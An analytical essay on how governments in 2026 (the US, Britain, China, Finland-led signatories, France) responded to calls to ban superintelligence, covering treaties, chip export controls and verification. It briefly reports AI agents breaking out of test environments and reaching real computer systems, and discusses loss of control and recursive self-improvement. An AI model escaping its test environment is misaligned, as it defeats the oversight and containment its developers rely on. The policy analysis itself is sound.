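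Trump told the Assembly that every major new technology brings challenges, and that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has credited him with the word "guardrails". Trump objected to foreigners having a say in those guardrails.

In the same speech, Trump announced that American officials would call AI "super intelligence". He thought that "artificial" undersold the technology, and said the new name was "much more accurate", according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026). The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence". The change could complicate a renunciation, because in official American usage a promise not to build super intelligence would now mean a promise not to build AI at all. Diplomats would need another term, and opponents of a narrow ban could use the government's own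 vocabulary to describe it as a ban on all AI.

The next day the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. In two days, foreign diplomats who wanted to know what the United States intended had therefore heard different answers from the president and the heads of its best-known laboratories.

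Trump's next step was a voluntary accord to address concerns about AI, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the accord on 2 October, along with his refusal to work with Beijing on the subject despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The accord is a weak signal to a rival because companies can leave it whenever they like and the government gives up nothing. The refusal to work with China matters more because it suggests that Trump objects to mutual restraint as well as to American restraint.

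One of the main arguments in Washington against sweeping limits is that China would carry on while the United States slowed down, as Cappelletti reported when Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Americans who argue this are accusing their own country of naivety, since they assume that an American ban would be sincere and that China would take advantage of it. Chinese officials can follow this debate, and if they conclude that many in Congress regard stopping alone as a blunder, they have good reason to expect a later Congress to repeal any ban that passed.

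In reply, Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan was an arch-conservative who was "smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev", and that the two worked out a nuclear treaty. "I think we can do that again now," he added. He accepted that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately take cooperation between the United States and China. He also thought that Trump understood little about the issue and worried mainly about the economic cost of a slowdown, which fits what Trump said at the UN.

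The Reagan-Gorbachev precedent supports a treaty better than it supports the bill. Reagan gave up missiles only under an agreement that bound both sides. The Sanders-Casar ban would bind the United States while its diplomats were still looking for a partner, and the bill's critics worry about that interval. Sanders could answer that Gorbachev went first with his test moratorium, but Reagan never matched it.

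Other American politicians have offered regulation. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order on 18 September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced his own plan four days later. Cappelletti describes both as possible 2028 presidential candidates who were hurrying to show that they took the issue seriously. A new president might therefore regulate AI much more strictly without prohibiting superintelligence.

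### London

The British government's view of the danger changed considerably during 2026, but its view of a ban hardly did. On 26 January a minister told the House of Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it. In the exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduced, the minister also said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. A Liberal Democrat peer pointed out that Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the companies making the most powerful models, and that 18 months later the government had not even published a consultation.

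Three days later the Lords debated a proposal for an international moratorium on superintelligence. The transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026) contains the frankest British objections to the idea, though the peers who made them did not speak for the government. Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term. She thought that while Trump was in the White House, the United States would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct countries that tried. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who belongs to no party, talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and at the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Paul Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, accepted that enforcing a moratorium would be even harder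 than agreeing on one, but considered it "our only hope".

Philip Hunt, the Labour peer who had called the debate, answered that countries had made arms treaties in equally turbulent times, and that more than 98% of countries had ratified the ban on chemical weapons. He also borrowed an example from the Conservative peer Dido Harding. In the 1980s, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old, when nobody could keep one alive for more than two days. Harding thought British researchers later gained an advantage because Warnock had settled the moral question before the technology made it urgent.

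Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is a good argument for legislating early, but a weaker one for expecting other countries to follow. The limit was easy to accept because no laboratory could then keep embryos alive that long. Older embryos also had no military use, so Britain could set its limit without worrying that another country would gain power by ignoring it.

Hunt also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that month that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. That condition would help a group that was ready to stop together, but it leaves open who should move first.

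After the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and reached real computer systems, ministers sounded more worried. On 7 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if its abilities grew faster than the means of controlling it. He called the risks "inherently transnational" and said that no country could address them alone. But he thought existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He offered money and guidance, including £115 million for programmes on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He wanted Britain to develop the most advanced AI rather than watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere".

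Alex Sobel introduced his bill to prohibit superintelligence the next day. The government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures on threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The letter of 11 September asked for the bill and for "a coalition of the willing" through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. Its signatories ranged from John McDonnell, on Labour's left, to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. According to Stan, the government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

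On the same day, Goldsmith also tabled a written question about what the government was discussing with other countries to reduce the dangers of superintelligent AI. The peer Stewart Wood answered for the Foreign Office on 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He listed the existing regulators, the AI Security Institute's exchanges with its counterparts abroad, and a network for the science of AI testing that Britain chairs and the United States belongs to. He mentioned neither a prohibition nor a treaty. Five days earlier, in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, Narayan (2026) had promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not exclude a ban but does not commit the government to anything.

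Britain's policy of regulating AI at the point of use misses dangers that arise earlier. By Narayan's own account, every one of the summer's incidents arose during testing or development, before any hospital or bank had used the system, so a medical device regulator would not have been involved. If superintelligence is dangerous, it may be dangerous at that same stage, so the British approach does not really answer the people who want a ban, even if it works well for ordinary AI.

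Pressure on the government continued through the autumn. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of a threat to humanity's survival within ten years above 10%, and Burnham then acknowledged "risks to national security" in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The first Commons chamber debate on regulating advanced AI was due on 19 November. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, would ask for binding rules and for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence".

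On 30 November Burnham went considerably further, reading a committee of MPs a letter that the government's AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. Its experts believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI might come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The campaigners argue from nearly the same premise.

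Burnham did not draw the campaigners' conclusion. The transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows him setting out four principles:

- people must be able to control AI at every level, and to notice and intervene when it goes wrong;
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories;
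- governments should aim to get the most benefit from AI while closing down the risks.

He wanted the G20 to agree on a compact in 2027, but said the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act. Two days earlier he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis.

A ban would also need inspectors inside laboratories, so Burnham's plan could lay the groundwork for one. But a rival government might worry about his remark that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of "good actors" and keep them from bad ones. He had just been talking about cyberattacks and probably meant criminals. An official in Beijing could still wonder who would decide which governments counted as good, especially if the official already feared that the first countries to build superintelligence would lock the others out.

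The choice of forum also limits what Burnham can say. Unlike a coalition of the willing, the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. Trump is to hand over the G20 presidency at a summit in Miami, and Burnham needs his agreement to any compact. That would give Burnham good reason not to call for a ban, whatever he thinks of one privately.

### The Call for Control

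Finland and Norway led the most widely supported answer from countries without a leading laboratory. Their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September, cites the summer's incidents and the warnings of scientists and executives. The signatories want mandatory testing and common standards. They also want companies to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" the international institution.

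The official list, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a total of 21 countries and the Commission, while Aguirre counted 22 countries. These totals probably come from counting names. The list was still open to new endorsements when Finland published it, so it may have grown.

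The 20 include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed, and neither did Japan or India. The United States and China were absent even though both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of advanced AI, at a British summit in 2023. Britain was absent too, although Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement.

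The signatories did not ask for a ban on superintelligence or explain why, but they had several likely reasons. Iceland or Moldova would give up almost nothing by promising not to build superintelligence, and the promise would reassure nobody, since neither country could build it soon. The signatories also want the technology. They insist that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and leaders from Africa and Central Asia might have read a ban as a way for rich countries to keep their lead. Twenty governments can also agree to "explore" an institution much more easily than they can agree on what it should forbid.

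The Dutch government, which signed the Call for Control, could do more than almost any other to slow the race by restricting exports of ASML's chip-printing machines, but the call does not mention chips.

The proposal that comes closest to restricting AI development is to convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. The signatories do not say who would set or measure the thresholds, or what the assembled states would do. If governments settled those points, they could use such a meeting to agree to stop. For now, a rival can infer that these 20 governments take the danger seriously and would probably welcome restraint by others, but not that they have given anything up.

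The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2025 Statement, welcomed that week's calls and wanted more. In his statement of 24 September, Aguirre asked every country for licences and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. He also asked them to make companies legally liable, and executives criminally liable, when their systems cause significant harm, and to bar any company that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets. This last demand suits the signatories well because a country with no laboratories cannot stop a company from training a model in California, but together with the European Union it can threaten the sales that pay for the next one.

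Four days later, Mark Brakel (2026), the Institute's policy director, wrote in *We must pressure AI companies* that the Call for Control was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks alone. He warned governments not to give the companies a "liability shield" in return for their cooperation. Following Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, he asked countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify what AI chips were doing, to make a future deal between the United States and China possible.

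Neither man asked the signatories to prohibit superintelligence outright, although the Institute demands this in its own Statement. They may have judged that governments which had just agreed on testing would accept licences more readily than a ban. Brakel's request for verification hardware addresses the rival's problem most directly, because a state that could prove what its chips were doing would not need others to trust it.

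### The Paris declaration

The declaration signed in Paris on 9 November covers similar ground to the Call for Control, but this time companies signed as well as national leaders. France signed alongside Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had all signed the Call for Control. The ten companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They would publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, and developers would have to meet strict safety standards overseen by national authorities, according to the text from the Prime Minister of Canada.

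Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, also signed the Paris text. Bengio had signed the 2025 Statement, so he has supported both a prohibition on superintelligence and a declaration in favour of building advanced AI. The two positions are compatible if the advanced AI stays well short of superintelligence, but the Paris text sets no such limit. A rival could not tell from it whether France or Canada would object if one of the companies that signed with them built a superintelligence and passed its tests.

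The signatories also agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks by itself. Narayan had told MPs much the same in September. People who want a treaty can cite this, and so can people who think it pointless for one country to stop alone. None of the signatories used it to argue for either position.

### Did any government call a ban naive or a ploy?

| Date (2026) | Who answered | What they were answering | Their answer | Reading it implies |
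|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | American opponents of sweeping limits | Proposals to slow AI at home | China would carry on | Naivety, on their own country's part |
| September | British government | Sobel's bill and the lawmakers' letter | Not the right approach | None stated; prefers oversight |
| 21 September | 20 states and the European Commission | The summer's incidents | Testing, standards, perhaps an institution | None; a ban does not come up |
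| 22 September | Trump | Calls for international control | A "globalist scheme" that would hold back growth | Ploy, by international officials |
| 9 November | Six states | Risks of the most advanced models | Shared evaluation and standards | None; they want to build advanced AI |
| 30 November | Burnham | The AI Security Institute's warning | Control, transparency and verification | None stated; a ban does not come up |

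None of these governments seems to have explicitly called a prohibition naive. Trump came closest to calling a prohibition a ploy, but he was talking about oversight. The Chinese government's complaint of "fear-mongering" was a reply to American businessmen and concerned a slowdown. Most of the others said they preferred testing, standards and inspection. As of 6 December, none of them appears to have moved to a ban.

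It is hard to know how much the ministers' politeness means. A British minister who thought the ban naive would have had little to gain by saying so, when 15 former ministers had signed the letter asking for it and a majority of the public had told pollsters they would outlaw AI smarter than humans. The Lords debate suggests that some did hold this view. Peers with no department to defend can speak more freely than ministers, and Neville-Jones and Tarassenko both said, in effect, that a moratorium would fail because others would not join it or could not be held to it.

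Officials who doubt that a worldwide ban would last or could be enforced should be at least as doubtful of a Chinese or American promise made without inspectors. Trump's response to such a promise is harder to predict. If he thinks the danger is a fiction, he might see a Chinese renunciation as a trick to make the United States relax, or as a gift, and in either case he would have no reason to match it.

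## How the calls read in China, and China's appeals in the United States

The United States and China are the two states whose restraint matters most. Their leaders met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI both times. Neither country has renounced superintelligence, so the only evidence is how each reacts to milder talk of caution from the other.

Less evidence is available for China because censors limit what Chinese media can publish, officials seldom go beyond prepared statements, and foreigners often see only translated fragments of what Chinese scholars write. The Chinese government may have studied a petition closely even if it has not publicly answered it.

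### Chinese answers to the calls

The bluntest official reaction is Beijing's charge of "fear-mongering" in response to American calls for a slowdown in September. The charge implies that the speakers exaggerate the danger, but gives no motive. A Chinese official might think that American executives are advertising their products, want rules too expensive for smaller competitors, or hope to slow China down.

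Official briefings seldom help settle such questions. On 7 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about rumours of AI talks with the United States. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication, according to Shao and Feng's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*. A month later, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the talks would begin and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department in charge, according to a Wallstreetcn item (2026).

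The Sanders-Casar bill did reach Chinese readers. ifeng's *美国新提案遏制前沿AI发展，违规实体/开发者最高监禁20年* (2026), on a popular news portal, summarised an American technology site's report without taking a position. It covered the prison terms, the forced dissolution of companies and the sponsors' hope of a worldwide ban through international agreements and coordination with allies. It left out export controls, which the sponsors also list as a way to achieve that ban and which a Chinese official would probably notice first. The item came from a technology website and is not evidence of what the government thinks.

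Whether a halt would freeze China in second place depends on where the limit is set. If the limit is above what either country can build, the leader reaches it first and has to wait there, so the follower can catch up. If it is below what both can already build, each keeps the models and chips it has, and the leader stays ahead. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4 when Chinese companies had nothing comparable, so it would mainly have restrained American laboratories. A ban on superintelligence alone would also leave China room to catch up. A worldwide cap on training at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, as in the MIRI draft or PauseAI's proposal, would do much more to preserve an American lead.

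American executives have given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An American can sincerely hold both concerns, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted a slower race in which the United States stayed in front.

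Some senior Chinese scientists share the campaigners' worries. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the one-sentence warning of May 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. That July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them.

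Andrew Yao, who signed the 2025 Statement, had supported more specific limits at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where he joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other Chinese and Western scientists in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Greg Casar now promotes a similar ban on recursive self-improvement, though routine approvals could satisfy the Beijing red line.

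Yao is an establishment figure. Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work at Tsinghua. The authorities therefore probably don't regard concern about superintelligence as disloyal, but Yao's signature isn't government policy. Chinese leaders can gain some goodwill abroad by letting respected scientists sign foreign appeals, while remaining free to build whatever they like.

### Human control, but no prohibition

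The Chinese government's usual phrase is that AI must always remain under human control. It appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in October 2023, and he repeated it at both of his autumn 2026 meetings with Trump. In Washington he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which carries Xinhua's account, reports that in Shenzhen he called for more coordination against AI's security risks.

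Chinese diplomats have occasionally gone a little further. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people should be able to stop AI at critical moments. A government can want that ability without intending to use it soon.

China appears never to have endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence. Its formula could support a prohibition, since a system that nobody can control would violate it. But the formula would also allow a superintelligence that the Chinese state controlled, which is what a government afraid of being dominated would fear most. It also sets no threshold or date and provides for no inspector, so it would be hard to show that China had broken it.

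Arms control gives some reason to read such language carefully. At UN talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China's definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little. American analysts noticed this, and that the Chinese military was working on drone swarms at the time. If China ever proposed a ban on superintelligence, other governments would probably check whether it covered development and whether it covered anything China was planning to build.

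China also prefers the UN to the forum it used with Trump. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China was changing its position. The reporter said China had long supported a broad, multilateral approach, but the new arrangement with Washington looked more like the American idea of warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026). He didn't say how the two would fit together. The Express Tribune reported the same answer under a warmer headline, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

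The choice of forum matters because a worldwide prohibition would need one. Xi wants a UN-centred system, where Beijing has a veto in the Security Council and support from many developing countries. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged coordination between the two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Direct talks are therefore the only format both currently accept.

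### The September summit and the Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trade officials laid the groundwork. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met a Chinese team the weekend before the summit, and the two sides discussed AI alongside tariffs. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden.

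Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September and discussed AI with Trump on the 24th. Late the next day, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but some analysts valued the working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

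The name could mislead readers who know the campaigns, since the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said China had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's report from Shenzhen used "super intelligence" only when summarising Trump, and "artificial intelligence" when summarising Xi.

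| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for serious incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Who should be in charge of AI | "Human judgment" | Humans, "always" |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting |
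| Prohibition of superintelligence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

These differences are small, and diplomats often let each side describe an agreement in its own words. They would matter much more in a treaty on superintelligence, where the definition would determine what each country had to stop.

The incident channel could be the more useful result. If an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

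Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published the most detailed Chinese agenda for November. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left specific questions for the next round. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprints the commentary, lists three:

- common categories and grades of risk, starting with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
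- rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines, the information to share and the consequences of failing to report;
- a wider setting for the talks, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

The reporting rules go well beyond a hotline because they would oblige governments to disclose accidents or face consequences. According to the commentary, without such reports there would be no collection of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. None of the three items would slow AI development, but a ban would also need agreed definitions of "major risk" and "loss of control".

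Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought federal cooperation might be slow and California could go first. Sympathetic Americans might see this as a sensible way to build trust with the state where most of the leading laboratories are based, while suspicious ones might see an attempt to go around the federal government.

By 2 October, a week after the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Even when he agreed to the alert system, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

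Bessent nevertheless said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, whose purpose included preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported. A Chinese official comparing this speech with Trump's remarks might reasonably ask which of them spoke for the government, and might conclude that the policy depended on Bessent staying in office.

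By the first week of December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials may have counted this as the promised exchange. In September Bessent had said that senior officials would meet there to discuss runaway AI agents and an emergency line, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still proposed that the talks next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese business outlet Caixin.

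The main reported result of the Shenzhen meeting was an agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's account, reports that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

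Keeping a human involved in major military decisions requires little sacrifice from either country. Commanders want to decide when to start a war, and the word "major" excludes smaller operations. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In signalling theory, this is "cheap talk", but rivals that can agree on such statements may find it easier to discuss commitments that require more of them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

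### How Americans read Chinese restraint

American officials talk mostly about what China can do, and rarely about whether Xi means what he says about human control. Bessent said that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same interview he insisted that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He was prepared to accept China's word only where both countries already wanted the same thing.

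The cyberattacks are real evidence of danger but weak evidence about the Chinese government's intentions. In the Reuters report, Bessent did not say who had carried them out. Criminals anywhere can use a model that its developer has released for download, whatever the developer's government wants. A better test of those intentions would be whether Beijing restricted such releases once it knew criminals were using the models.

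China's sincerity matters even less under Trump's position. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News. Someone who believes that will not slow down even for an honest rival. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries had an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that both had also declared how much AI mattered for global competition. This made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

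American scepticism also rests on older dealings with China that did not concern superintelligence. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw Chinese intrusions fall, but the decline had started about a year before the agreement, and in late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Americans can use this as evidence that Chinese promises don't last, though it also suggests that China may change its behaviour for a while when the stakes are moderate.

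Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. This is the most relevant Chinese promise, and it is unilateral and unconditional, like the renunciation of superintelligence that Miotti wants from the United States. For decades China also kept a small arsenal, which fits the promise because a country that only intends to retaliate needs fewer weapons. Many American officials still discount it. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of American nuclear forces, told senators that he could "drive a truck through" the policy. China has since built up its arsenal quickly, which has made the promise harder to believe.

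A Chinese promise not to build superintelligence would be easier to check, at least in principle, than a promise not to use a weapon, because nobody can inspect an intention. But the nuclear case shows that a country can repeat a promise for sixty years without convincing a rival's commanders, who look at what it is building. American officials would presumably treat a Chinese renunciation the same way if data centres in China kept growing.

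Americans and Chinese would also have different doubts. A Chinese official has reason to worry that the next American president will repeal a ban, but the repeal would be public and give China some warning. An American official has less reason to worry about elections in China, and more reason to fear that the Communist Party could secretly drop its policy. Inspectors who could stay after the first year would therefore do more to reassure Washington, and support from both American parties would do more to reassure Beijing. Reactive devaluation would probably make both measures less reassuring.

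Max Tegmark argues that the Communist Party would never allow a technology that might overthrow it. This gives Americans a different reason to believe in Chinese restraint, one that depends on Xi's wish to stay in power rather than on trust in him. The argument fails if Chinese leaders come to think that their own engineers can control a superintelligence. They may already lean that way, since they say both countries have "the capability" to ensure human control.

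### Chips and the credibility of an American ban

American controls on chip exports give China its most concrete reason for suspicion. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the United States imposed sweeping controls on sales to China. Chinese officials have since described such controls as an effort to preserve American dominance, which is hard to deny given what Sullivan said. Private citizens issued the call to pause AI less than six months after the controls, but a reader in Beijing could easily connect it to them.

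On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy, and only under licence. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the chip dispute unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Xi had proposed cooperation on AI before the summit, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

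If the United States renounced superintelligence but kept the chip controls, keeping them would be only weak evidence of a ploy, because a sincere American government might well want them as insurance against Chinese cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of sincere governments and 95% of insincere ones would keep the controls. A Chinese official who had put the chance of American sincerity at 40% should then lower it only to 36% if the controls stayed, but raise it to 73% if the United States lifted them. By keeping them, the United States would give up a chance to send a strong signal of sincerity.

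The controls would do more damage by raising what China stands to lose if the United States cheated. In the earlier example, a country that would lose 3 if its rival cheated needed to be 60% confident that the rival would stop too before it stopped. A country short of chips would take longer to recover from cheating, and if that raised its loss from 3 to 4, it would need to be 67% confident. The controls would make it easier for the United States to stop. If they reduced its loss from Chinese cheating to 2, it would need to be only 50% confident.

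Sanders and Casar need an answer to the complaint that China would continue while the United States stopped, and export controls are a fairly good one. But the controls also make their ban look to Beijing like another stage of a policy that began as an open attempt to stay ahead of China. They could reduce this problem by offering to relax the controls for any country that accepted the same ban and inspections. Neither of their September summaries appears to make that offer.

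The offer would also lose value as China gets better at making its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, American chips will remain useful in bargaining for some years, but if China catches up sooner, the United States will have less to trade, and a worldwide ban will depend on monitoring Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

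Restricting rented computing power may also make verification harder. When a Chinese company trains a model in a data centre abroad, the operator has usage records that a government could ask to see. If the company moves the work to one in China, foreigners must rely on satellite images, intelligence, or whatever access Beijing grants.

Chips that report how they are being used could in principle help with both problems, because the United States could sell them to China and still check that nobody was using them to train a forbidden model. Mark Brakel wants governments to invest in such hardware for this purpose. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks, including tracking and remote shutdown, in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had "back doors". If Chinese officials suspect a hidden monitor in an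 ordinary American chip, they are unlikely to buy one with an openly declared monitor unless Chinese engineers help design it and can take it apart.
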